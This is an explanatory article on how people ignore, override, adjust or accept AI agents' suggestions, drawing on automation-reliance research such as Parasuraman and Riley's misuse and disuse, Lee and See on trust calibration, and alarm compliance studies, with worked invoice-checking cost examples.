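# How people respond to suggestions from AI agents: ignoring, overriding, adjusting and accepting

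## What a person can do with an agent's suggestion

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Researchers have not settled on one definition, but their definitions overlap heavily. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from a standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and its examples include actions as simple as fetching information from a website or clicking a button for the user. A couple of years ago, the public mostly knew AI models as chatbots that answered questions. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), current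 products also write and run code, manage files and carry out tasks across several applications.

A suggestion is anything an agent puts to a person for a decision, such as a recommendation, an alarm, a plan or a request to go ahead. It differs from an action in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's invoice for $4,800 and adds a proposal to pay it to a clerk's queue. If the clerk does nothing, the invoice stays unpaid. If the agent instead has authority to pay and does so overnight, the supplier keeps the money unless the clerk acts to get it back. In a middle case, the agent prepares the payment and waits for the clerk's approval, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does by default before each action.

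People may well respond differently when an agent advises them than when it acts for them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment with three AI advisors, asked participants which advisor they would consult about a situation and, separately, which they would let act on their behalf, for instance by writing and sending a reply. Participants could answer "None of them" to both questions. So far, actions that agents have taken can usually be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though Claude itself classified them.

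### From unseen to waved through

When the agent only suggests, the clerk can ignore the suggestion, that is, decide without taking it into account. She may never notice it because it sits below the bottom edge of her screen and she stops after the items above it. Or she may notice it but go back to the paper folder she has always used to pay suppliers, without asking herself whether the agent is right.

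A whole workplace can get into the habit of setting suggestions aside. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite a field study of diagnostic radiologists with AI tools. In two of the three departments, the radiologists found the AI's output so burdensome to engage with that they stopped using it in their final judgments, even though they knew it was there.

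Overriding a suggestion, unlike ignoring it, means considering it and deciding against it. The clerk looks for the order, finds that the firm never placed one, and refuses to pay. If the agent has already paid, she overrides it by recalling the payment. Adjusting a suggestion means accepting only part of it. If the invoice bills the firm for twelve chairs at $400 each but the warehouse received eleven, the clerk pays $4,400.

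A person can accept an agent's suggestion to pay a $4,800 invoice in two ways, and the supplier receives the same amount in both. She can compare the invoice with the order and the delivery note and pay after finding twelve chairs on all three, or she can click "approve" without checking because the agent has been right all month.

Researchers divide this range differently. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) asked participants to choose among four answers: they had not used the AI, they had done the task and then compared answers, they had looked at the AI's suggestion and then verified it, or they had always chosen what it suggested. The two middle answers divide "accepted after checking" by whether the person did their own work first or saw the suggestion first. The order may matter because a clerk who has already seen "$4,800" on the screen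 may look for reasons to agree with it.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used software logs instead in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*. Over five days, their assistant offered professional programmers 229 unrequested suggestions about code quality, and the researchers sorted the responses into three groups: engaging (opening the suggestion), dismissing (closing the notification) and ignoring (doing nothing). Programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after they had saved a finished piece of work, and dismissed 62% of those that came just after they had turned down an AI edit. These groups don't exactly match the clerk's options, because a programmer who engages has only opened the suggestion, and one who dismisses it may not have considered it. In earlier interviews with seven developers, Kuo and colleagues had learned that developers often rejected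 suggestions because they were switching to another task, not because they disapproved.

The steps are less distinct than a list suggests. In *Trust in automation*, a review that predates AI agents, Lee and See adopted Parasuraman and Riley's terms misuse and disuse, which roughly mean relying on automation too much and using it too little. For simplicity, they wrote as if a person either engages the automation or does not, but they added that real reliance is often graded.

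### Responses that look the same from outside

On Friday the firm's ledger shows the invoice as paid or unpaid. If it is unpaid, the clerk may have missed the suggestion, seen it and left it, or examined it and refused, or she may be waiting for the warehouse to call back. If it is paid, she may have checked the suggestion or accepted it without checking. She may also have ignored the agent and paid from her paper folder, in which case the payment matches a suggestion she didn't use. The $4,400 payment stands out, but it too could have come from the folder.

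Software projects record some of the ways developers respond to agents' suggestions. Before programmers merge a change into a shared project, others comment on it, and on the website GitHub a developer can mark each comment thread as resolved. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 such comments written by three coding agents. Developers had left 15,652 of them unresolved, and only 1,056 of those had drawn any reply. The other 93% cannot all be counted as rejections, because the record does not show whether nobody read the comment or somebody read it and thought it useless.

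The researchers read 470 discussions in which the developer who made the change had replied to the agent. In 114 of them, about a quarter, the developer had accepted the comment, often with a word like "Fixed" or "Done", without marking the thread as resolved, so an unresolved thread is a poor measure of rejection. In 67 the developer explained that the agent was wrong, in 112 that the code was deliberate, and in 25 the developer postponed the matter. The share accepted may not be the same for comments that got no reply, since people who reply may differ from people who don't.

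Accepting a suggestion can be a way of postponing the decision about it, as it was for many programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* (2022). The paper examined what programmers were doing while an AI coding assistant's suggestion was on their screen. When they were putting off thinking about the suggestion, they accepted it 98% of the time. When they were thinking about new code to write, they accepted it 12% of the time. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without thinking, against 18% of those they had verified first. A log that only counts acceptances would not distinguish between these two groups.

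Telling these responses apart requires recording more than the outcome. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded which websites participants visited, showing who had looked anything up before agreeing. Some participants checked whatever the question was, and others never did. The extension could not detect people who checked an answer against memory. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians in a simulated hospital room wore camera-equipped glasses that tracked where they directed their attention around an AI's dosing recommendation. Gaze data can distinguish physicians who never looked at the recommendation from those who looked and set it aside, but it can't show what they made of it.

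### Deciding twice

Most experiments get around part of this problem by asking for the decision twice. This set-up, called the judge-advisor system, comes from psychological research on how people take advice from one another. A person, the "judge", decides alone, sees a suggestion from the "advisor", here an AI, and then makes a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI, and 20 of them used a sequence of this kind.

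In a typical trial, from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The participant then sees the AI's prediction and an explanation and, to show that they read the explanation, has to pick out the features the AI highlighted. Finally, they make a new prediction and rate their confidence again.

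The first answer gives a baseline that the ledger lacks. If the clerk writes down $4,400 before she sees the agent's suggestion of $4,800, and then pays $4,800, the agent very probably moved her. If she wrote down $4,800 to begin with, her payment doesn't show whether the agent influenced her. For amounts like these, researchers can express the movement as a single number, the weight of advice, which is how far the final estimate moved from the first estimate toward the suggestion, as a share of the distance between those two.

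The steps that make these responses easier to tell apart also make the experiments less like ordinary work. A reading check removes the clerk who never noticed the suggestion. Requiring a first answer removes, or at least affects, the clerk who would have approved the invoice without checking it, because she has now worked out a figure of her own. Some experiments therefore show the suggestion from the start, which is more realistic, but then researchers cannot observe whether people change their minds. Another limitation is that participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were novices rather than people who make such decisions for a living.

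The physicians with the eye-tracking glasses followed the same sequence, but their task was closer to real work and had more at stake than guessing about a stranger's profile. A nurse asked each of them for doses of fluid and of a blood-pressure drug for a patient with sepsis. The AI's recommendation then appeared on a large display, and the physician confirmed or changed the doses.

### Trust is not reliance

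Asking the clerk for her opinion of the agent can't replace the experiment, because it measures her trust rather than her reliance. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that the agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, in this case following the agent's suggestions. Lee and See link the two using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit.

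Circumstances often keep people from acting on how much they trust an agent. A clerk who trusts the agent may have no time to open its queue, or may find that opening it takes more effort than it saves. She may also trust herself more. A clerk who thinks little of the agent may still approve everything it suggests if she has three hundred invoices and a deadline.

Confusing trust with reliance can make findings seem to disagree when they don't. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments on whether making an AI's workings visible increases trust. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and "trust" was the percentage of cases in which they followed the machine's prediction. That percentage rose when the workings were visible. In the other, people studied an algorithm for university admissions, and "trust" was their score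 on a survey scale, which did not change. Both results could be right, since the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust.

When researchers measure trust in automation and reliance on it in the same people, the link ranges from moderate to undetectable. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, self-reported trust correlated with agreement with the AI at 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement between participants. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the literature and found the average correlation across people "quite low". *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no link among 17 military aviators in a flight-like multitasking simulation. The kind of task and how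 heavy the workload felt did predict reliance, and aviators under more strain more often did what the automation prompted them to do. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, but the result fits the other findings.

Some researchers now decline to infer people's behavior from the trust they report. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an AI system for literature reviews that requires a researcher to approve its work at set points. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. The paper does not treat this as evidence that they would skip the checks. Conversely, Scharowski and colleagues point out that a person who follows a system does not necessarily trust it.

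### How far, and whether rightly

An experimenter can count how often people agree with an AI and how often they switch to its answer, but Raees and Papangelis note that neither count shows whether the AI's advice deserved to be followed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same distinction in a mathematical model of people who receive AI recommendations and make the final decision. The model treats a person's general propensity to rely on advice and their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect as separate quantities.

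A clerk who approves every invoice scores high on propensity and has shown no ability to discriminate, yet she will make no mistakes as long as the agent makes none. A clerk who refuses every invoice will stop every forgery but will also refuse every honest supplier. For any response to the $4,800 line, we therefore need to find out how far the person followed the agent and whether they should have.

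## Parasuraman and Riley on use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary for judging whether people rely on machines too much or too little comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman of the Catholic University of America and Victor Riley of the aircraft-controls maker Honeywell reviewed this research in *Humans and Automation*. They defined automation as a machine doing something that a person used to do, which covers an agent that pays invoices as well as an autopilot.

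Parasuraman and Riley organised their review around four terms. Use means that an operator, the person running the machine or process, voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how the change will affect human performance.

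Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply all four terms to AI in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, using them to design tests of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. They argue that because people can rely on AI too much or too little, a test has to measure both whether candidates catch the AI's errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Otherwise, a candidate who rewrote everything would seem to be checking carefully.

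### Use: switching automation on and off

Parasuraman and Riley wrote that trust, mental workload and risk influence whether people use automation. They warned that these factors interact, and that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will use automation and when. Two years earlier, in *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation* (1995), Riley had urged cockpit designers and certifiers to consider how pilots decide whether to use automation, since pilots might rely on it too much or too little.

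Riley's experiments show why it is hard to predict when people will use automation. The National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter in a book on air traffic control, describes several of them. In one, Riley and colleagues gave pilots a series of flight scenarios in an Airbus A320 simulator and examined when they used the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other devices. The pilots said that workload and the urgency of the situation influenced their choices most. But in other experiments, with students and with pilots, Riley found little if any tendency to choose automation more often when the task became more demanding. Perhaps people misjudge their own reasons. The National Research Council suggests another explanation, that workload changes behaviour only when it lasts, and participants in these experiments did mention fatigue as a factor.

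Workload can also discourage people from using an aid. Deciding whether to follow a machine's solution to a complex problem takes effort, which researchers call cognitive overhead. A person may work out her own solution, compare it with the machine's and pick one, which is more work than doing the job alone. If she expects only a small benefit, she may leave the aid switched off, especially if she overestimates her own ability.

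The effect of trust also depends on self-confidence. John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated juice-pasteurising plant, where they could control each subsystem by hand or leave it to the automation. People chose manual control when they were more confident in their own skill than they were trusting of the automation, and otherwise chose the automation. Two operators with equal trust in the machine could therefore make opposite choices. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) add in *A Framework of Automation Use* that some of Lee and Moray's participants leaned towards manual control and others towards automation, and that they rarely changed their minds within a session, even after a subsystem failed.

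Riley also found that students and pilots turned automation back on without delay after a failure, and continued to rely on it when it had failed. This surprised researchers, because earlier studies had suggested that trust recovers slowly after a failure. One possible explanation is that people overlook an occasional failure in a machine that usually works. In another experiment, however, Riley found that students preferred manual control even when it was clearly not the best strategy. Because Riley found people relying on automation both too much and too little, a general fondness for machines, or suspicion of them, cannot explain the results.

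### Misuse: the *Royal Majesty* and the beacon at Bogotá

In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its satellite navigation system failed "silently", as the National Research Council puts it, with no conspicuous sign to the crew. According to Lee and See, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts.

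The crew had other ways to find their position. According to Professional Mariner, the bridge had radar, a depth sounder with an alarm, and Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio signals from stations on land. The National Research Council notes that the crew did not monitor the other sources of position information that would have revealed the drift. In the terms of the previous section, for a day they accepted the displayed position without checking it.

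Parasuraman and Riley held that misuse can lead to monitoring failures, as on the *Royal Majesty*, and to biased decisions. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an example of a biased decision. In December 1995 an American Airlines crew was descending through a mountain valley towards Cali in Colombia. They typed part of the code for a radio beacon near Cali into the flight computer, which listed nearby beacons that matched. The first item was a beacon at Bogotá, far behind them. The crew selected the first item, as they habitually did, and the aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá and soon afterwards hit a mountain.

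The Cali list is more like an AI agent's suggestion than the ship's display is, because the computer offered several options in order and the crew chose one. Psychologists later used the term "automation bias" for cases where people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. The Cali crew may simply have been following a habit that had worked well on many earlier flights.

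Parasuraman and Riley named several causes of monitoring failures. One is workload. People monitor a machine well when that is their only job, but less well when they also have manual tasks. The crew of an Eastern Air Lines flight that crashed in the Florida Everglades were busy with a possible landing gear fault and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, though their instruments showed the descent. Another cause is constant reliability. People monitor a machine more closely when its reliability varies, presumably because they trust it less. The last cause is poor display of the machine's state, which was part of the problem on the *Royal Majesty*.

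Accident and incident reports are better evidence that people failed to monitor automation than of why they failed. Researchers found a probable monitoring failure in 77% of a set of pilots' incident reports. But they had selected those reports because they already suspected too much reliance on automation, and a tired or distracted crew can miss an instrument even if it doesn't much trust the autopilot.

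### Disuse: paper mills and false alarms

Lee and See's example of disuse comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computerised workplaces. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, so the mill owners lost some of the benefit of equipment they had paid for. Such a loss is less dramatic than a grounding and would seldom prompt an investigation, which may be one reason why the best-known cases in the field involve misuse.

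Parasuraman and Riley considered false alarms a common cause of disuse. Designers set alarms to miss as few dangers as possible, often without considering how rarely the danger arises, so most of the alarms an operator hears are false. Pilots distrusted early ground-proximity warning systems because they sounded so often without reason. Distrust can fade with experience. Many air traffic controllers were initially suspicious of automatic handoffs, which transfer responsibility for a flight from one controller to another, but accepted them after seeing how much work the handoffs saved.

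Disuse can persist even when people know that a machine performs better than they do. Dzindolet and colleagues report an experiment in which college students learned, after 200 trials, that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had. Two-thirds of them still chose to ignore its decisions. False alarms cannot explain that result, since the students had just seen figures showing that the aid was more accurate.

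### Abuse: the designer's and manager's part

Abuse happens before the operator has anything to respond to. Engineers and managers automate whatever the technology allows, often to cut costs or remove a source of human error, and the operator is left with the remaining work. Suppose the clerk's firm gives its agent every invoice it can read and leaves her the illegible ones, along with three hundred approvals a day. Nobody has checked whether a person can make that many sound decisions a day, and the firm will probably blame her for the mistakes.

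*Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, an online summary of the 1997 paper, mentions two of its cases. In one, a transit system's policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed to a train collision. The other shows how a designer's mistake can replace a pilot's. A sensor that detects whether an aircraft's weight is on its wheels can fail and block the pilot's action at exactly the wrong time.

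Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Operators who have nothing to do but watch a machine may come to rely on it without question, and those who must use a tool they distrust may find a way around it. According to the National Research Council, operators are likely to resort to "creative disablement" when company policy or federal regulation requires such a tool. Rules often forbid that too, so pilots can be at fault whatever they do.

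It isn't always clear whether a case is misuse or abuse. The usual account of the *Royal Majesty* is that the crew relied too much on its equipment. *On Your Watch*, a study of automation on ships' bridges, puts more weight on the equipment itself. It argues that automation changes the task it was meant to support, creates new ways of making errors and delays the chance to detect them. On this reading, the designer was partly at fault for a navigation system that could fail without a conspicuous sign. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies. An owner who sees only misuse will retrain the officers, while one who sees abuse will also change the display.

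### The same click can be use or misuse

Ignoring, overriding, adjusting and accepting describe what a person does, whereas misuse and disuse are judgments about it that also require knowing something about the machine. Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse as relying on an aid when a rational person, trying to maximise gains or minimise losses, would have ignored it, and disuse as failing to rely on it when such a person would have relied on it.

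Approving an invoice without checking it can be sensible or misuse, depending on how often invoices are wrong. Suppose a check takes $5 of the clerk's time and catches every error, and paying a wrong invoice costs the firm $400. If one invoice in a hundred is wrong, checking saves an average of $4 per invoice, less than the $5 it costs, so approving without looking is sensible. If one in twenty is wrong, checking saves an average of $20 per invoice, so approving without looking is misuse.

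By this standard, a bad outcome doesn't prove misuse. At one error in a hundred, the clerk who never checks will eventually pay a wrong invoice, even though she followed the better policy. A researcher who counts over-reliance case by case would record that payment as an error. Both approaches lead to the same conclusion about the *Royal Majesty*, because comparing the position with another instrument would have taken the officers very little effort, and a grounding is expensive.

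Overriding or ignoring an agent can also be either disuse or good judgement. The clerk's override is disuse if she has no good reason to reject the suggestion of an agent that is nearly always right, but finding that the firm never ordered the chairs would justify it. Ignoring an alarm may be disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because the operator neglects it, but it is not disuse by Dzindolet and colleagues' standard if the alarm is false so often that responding does more harm than good. Researchers quote the two definitions interchangeably because they are so similar, even though they give different results in a case like this.

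"Use" fits the responses worst, because it concerns the machine as a whole rather than any one suggestion. The clerk can leave the agent running all year and still override half of its suggestions. In a thesis on automation errors, Drzakowski separates the decision whether to use an automated system from the decision whether to monitor it for errors. The word "use" tends to cover both. In a simulated airport security task, 253 students searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could choose to use an automatic screener. A student could err by leaving a good screener off, or by turning it on and failing to monitor it. Deciding whether to check a suggestion before accepting it is part of the monitoring decision.

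None of the four terms covers adjusting. When the clerk pays $4,400 of a $4,800 invoice because one chair is missing, she relies on the agent for the price and the supplier's details, and on the warehouse for the number of chairs. Lee and See called reliance graded because automation can combine many modes in complex ways. An operator can depend on some modes and not others.

### Trust that matches capability

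Lee and See shifted attention from the act of relying on automation to the trust behind it. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and may lead to disuse. Since the right amount of trust depends on the machine, simply making people trust machines more, or less, doesn't solve the problem.

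Lee and See use the word resolution for how closely a person's trust follows differences in capability, which calibration alone doesn't measure. If an update raises the agent's accuracy from 80% to 99% and the clerk's trust barely changes, her trust has poor resolution. Lee and See also describe functional specificity, which is high when a person trusts each function of the machine according to what that function can do.

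Suppose the agent reads typed invoices correctly 99% of the time and handwritten ones 80% of the time, and four in five invoices are typed. Overall, it is right about 95% of the time. A clerk who expects 95% accuracy on every invoice is well calibrated on average, but she trusts the agent too little on typed invoices and far too much on handwritten ones. She will waste time checking the typed invoices and miss errors in the handwritten ones, and knowing the agent's overall accuracy would not prevent this.

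Even people whose trust in automation matches its reliability cannot always act on that trust. An A320 pilot who distrusts one automated function may have to leave it on, because overriding it means disabling much of the flight control or flight management system.

### Where the choice goes wrong

Hall Beck, Mary Dzindolet and Linda Pierce, psychologists who worked on the US Army-funded framework of 2001, later sorted the mistakes that produce misuse and disuse by where they occur in a decision (*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, 2002). They start with recognition errors, in which a person doesn't realise that she has both an automated and a manual option. For example, the clerk may not know that the agent can compare delivery notes. In an appraisal error, she knows about both options but misjudges how well one of them would work. In an action error,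 she knowingly picks the option with the worse expected outcome.

The 2001 framework mostly concerns appraisal. Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are, and that both estimates are prone to bias. People tend to overrate themselves and to expect too much of machines they haven't yet worked with. In one study, students were told they would have imperfect help with 200 images. Those expecting help from a computer predicted it would make about 14 errors, while those expecting help from another student predicted about 46. If the proposal is right, making an aid more accurate won't increase its use until people believe it is more reliable than they are.

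The researchers tested reliance itself by showing students about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for about three-quarters of a second. Roughly half contained a camouflaged soldier. In one experiment, a computer program displayed "present" or "absent" before the student answered. Students erred 27% of the time when the program was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, and Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse was more common than disuse. That gap is weak evidence for the conclusion, because students who were influenced by the program at all would do worse when it was wrong. A more informative result is that students did not rely more on a program that was right 90% of the time than on one that was right 60% of the time, although they had learned its accuracy at the start.

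In related experiments, the students answered first and saw the program's verdict afterwards. They then chose whether their own answers or the program's would determine how many cafeteria coupons they won, at 50 cents for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. The researchers attribute the switch from misuse to disuse to the order of events, because people who see the suggestion first may take it as a shortcut. But order may not be the whole explanation, since the experiment that found misuse asked for a judgement on each photograph, while those that found disuse asked for a single choice about whose performance would count.

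The students' written reasons suggest that not all of them had misjudged the program. Nearly a quarter in one experiment said they trusted it less than themselves, which fits an appraisal error. Others felt they ought to earn the reward themselves, and one thought it more "fair" to be paid for personal performance. Nine of the 54 students who had worked with a computer gave this kind of reason, as did 24 of the 55 who had worked with another person's answers. Giving up coupons for that reason is an action error if only the coupons matter, but it is less clearly an error if the student also cares about having earned them.

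Dzindolet and colleagues also expected effort to affect reliance. They predicted that people who are tired, bored or busy with several tasks would rely more on an aid, as they would on a capable colleague in a group. Their framework is less clear about the effect of higher stakes. They reasoned that people who care greatly about the result will do the work themselves, so disuse may be the larger danger in combat. They mentioned Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems. Yet they also predicted that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. They had not varied the stakes, so these predictions could not be tested against their results.

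## Responding to alarms and to silence

Dzindolet and colleagues' program displayed "present" or "absent" for every photograph, but most alarms sound only when they detect something, so people also have to decide what to do when nothing sounds. The same is true of an AI agent that only reports problems. Suppose the clerk's agent reads every invoice and flags those that look forged. The clerk has to decide whether to investigate the flagged invoices and whether to pay the others without checking them.

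The industrial engineer Joachim Meyer suggested separating responses to alarms from responses to silence in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) built a general analysis of warnings around the distinction. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds. Meyer calls holding back when no alarm sounds "reliance", but other researchers use that word for following suggestions of any kind, so "reliance on silence" is clearer. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. People comply if they leave the building when it goes off, and they rely on its silence if they stay inside because it hasn't.

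People can respond either way with or without checking first. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang call it blind compliance when someone leaves as soon as the smoke detector sounds, and verified compliance when she looks for smoke first. They had 41 students use a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while an aid reported "danger" or "safe" for a set of four photographs, any of which might show a person. A "safe" report was the equivalent of silence. The students could see only one task at a time, so they had to leave the circle to check the photographs.

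In the last 25 of 100 trials, about 15 students followed more than 90% of the alarms without checking, and about as many followed fewer than 10% without checking. For the "safe" verdicts, 20 students were above 90% and 6 were below 10%. So at least nine students almost never acted on an alarm without checking but did accept some "safe" verdicts unchecked. A single score for how often each student followed the aid would not show this difference.

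### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoices are forged. The agent flags 90 of the forgeries, but it also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 genuine invoices.

| | Forged | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is 90 out of 585, or 15.4%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are rightly left unflagged, is 9,405 out of 9,415, or 99.9%.

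Most flags are false because genuine invoices outnumber forgeries 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the genuine ones produces many false alarms. If 1,000 of the 10,000 invoices were forged, about two-thirds of the same agent's flags would be correct. Alarm systems in actual use can have the same problem. Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that well over half the alarms from some air traffic control systems that warn of possible collisions may be false.

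As with unchecked approvals, whether the clerk should act on a flag depends on costs as well as probabilities. If a check costs C and always prevents the loss L from a forgery, the check is worthwhile when the probability p that the invoice is forged exceeds C/L. The flag matters because it changes p, which is 15.4% for flagged invoices and about 0.11% for the rest.

At the earlier prices of $5 for a check and $400 for a wrong payment, C/L is 1.25%. Checking a flagged invoice saves $61.54 on average, far more than the $5 it costs, while checking an unflagged one saves only 42 cents. The clerk should therefore check the flagged invoices and pay the others. Her checks will cost $2,925 and the ten missed forgeries $4,000, for a total of $6,925. Checking nothing would cost $40,000, and checking everything $50,000. The agent is very useful even though about 85% of its flags are false.

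Now suppose each check requires hiring an investigator for $100. C/L rises to 25%, which is higher than the 15.4% chance that a flagged invoice is forged. Checking all 585 flagged invoices would cost $58,500 and prevent $36,000 in losses, so the clerk should ignore every flag. This is the cheapest policy, though an observer might mistake it for disuse. If instead a check costs $5 and a forgery costs $10,000, C/L is 0.05%, and she should check every invoice, including those without a flag.

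With these error rates, the agent's flags should affect what the clerk does only if a check costs between about 0.1% and 15% of the loss it could prevent. If a check costs less than that, she should check every invoice, which means high compliance with alarms and no reliance on silence. If it costs more, she should check none, which means no compliance and high reliance. An overall rate of agreement would be misleading in both cases. For example, a clerk who checks nothing ignores every alarm but still acts as the agent indicates on 94% of invoices, because the agent leaves that many unflagged.

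By the same reasoning, compliance with alarms should depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance on silence only on how often silence is right (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*).

People don't always choose the cheapest policy. In some experiments they match probabilities, which means the share of alarms they respond to is about the same as the share that are true. A clerk who did this would check about 90 of the 585 flagged invoices and, if she picked them at random, find about 14 forgeries. She should check all 585 if a check costs $5, and none if it costs $100. Matching makes sense only if she can tell which flags are more likely to be right.

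A group can also appear to be matching on average when its members are not. Schuler and Yang's aid was right in 70% of its alarms and 84% of its "safe" verdicts. Over the session, average blind compliance rose from 29% to 54% and average blind reliance on silence from 44% to 65%, so both moved towards the aid's accuracy. But most individuals had settled near one extreme or the other. Schuler and Yang also describe an earlier experiment by Bliss in which just under 10% of participants went to an extreme, ignoring an alarm that was right 25% of the time and following one that was right 75% of the time.

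### Are the two responses independent?

If people reasoned like the ideal clerk, false alarms would reduce only their compliance with alarms, and misses would reduce only their reliance on silence. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006). In two experiments, 32 and 24 people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an imperfect alarm. People handled the failures worse when the alarm gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures, presumably because they were watching the gauges themselves. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent".

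*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) recorded where 39 student pilots looked while flying a similar simulation with ten system failures. One group had a perfect alarm and another had no alarm. A third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and a fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

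When an alarm sounded while the pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with the perfect alarm took 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges. Those whose alarm mostly missed failures took 4.0 seconds, so the misses hadn't made them slower to comply. Those whose alarm mostly gave false alarms took 16 seconds, almost as long as the 19 seconds that pilots with no alarm took to look after a failure began.

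The pilots' behaviour when the alarm was silent fit Meyer's analysis less well. As the analysis would predict, they spent 5.7% of their viewing time on the gauges if the alarm was perfect and 18.6% if it mostly missed failures. But pilots with frequent false alarms spent 11.3%, close to the 13% of those with no alarm. Wickens and colleagues suggested that the false alarms had caused a more general distrust. That alarm had also missed one failure, however, which may explain some of the extra watching.

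The next experiment removed this ambiguity. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students two tasks at once. They had to hold a drifting target steady with a joystick and press a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge went out of range, which happened in half of the 80 test trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely 32 times. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

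Misses affected only how much students relied on the alarm's silence. Students whose alarm missed most failures responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). False alarms slowed this response to 1.69 seconds, but the students who got them still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge.

False alarms also affected what students did when the alarm was silent. In the false-alarm group, silence was always correct, so students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even before any alarm in a trial, their joystick error averaged 243, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect alarm or no alarm, evidently because they were giving some of their attention to the gauge. The effect hardly showed in their decisions. They agreed with correct silence 92% of the time, compared with 93%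 for students with the perfect alarm.

Dixon and colleagues offered several explanations. Frequent sounds may be distracting in themselves. Students may also have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster, though they judged it more slowly. Or false alarms may be easier to notice than misses and make people think the whole system is poor. People can recognize a false alarm as soon as they check it, but they may not learn of a miss until the end of the trial, if at all.

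In 2012 Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested whether noticeability was the explanation. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was there or a green cue that it was not, and feedback after every trial made both kinds of error plain. The researchers varied the accuracy of one colour and held the other at 90%. Changing the accuracy of green cues from 75% to 95% did not detectably change how people used red ones. But people used green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, and made no measurable use of them when red cues were right only 75% of the time.

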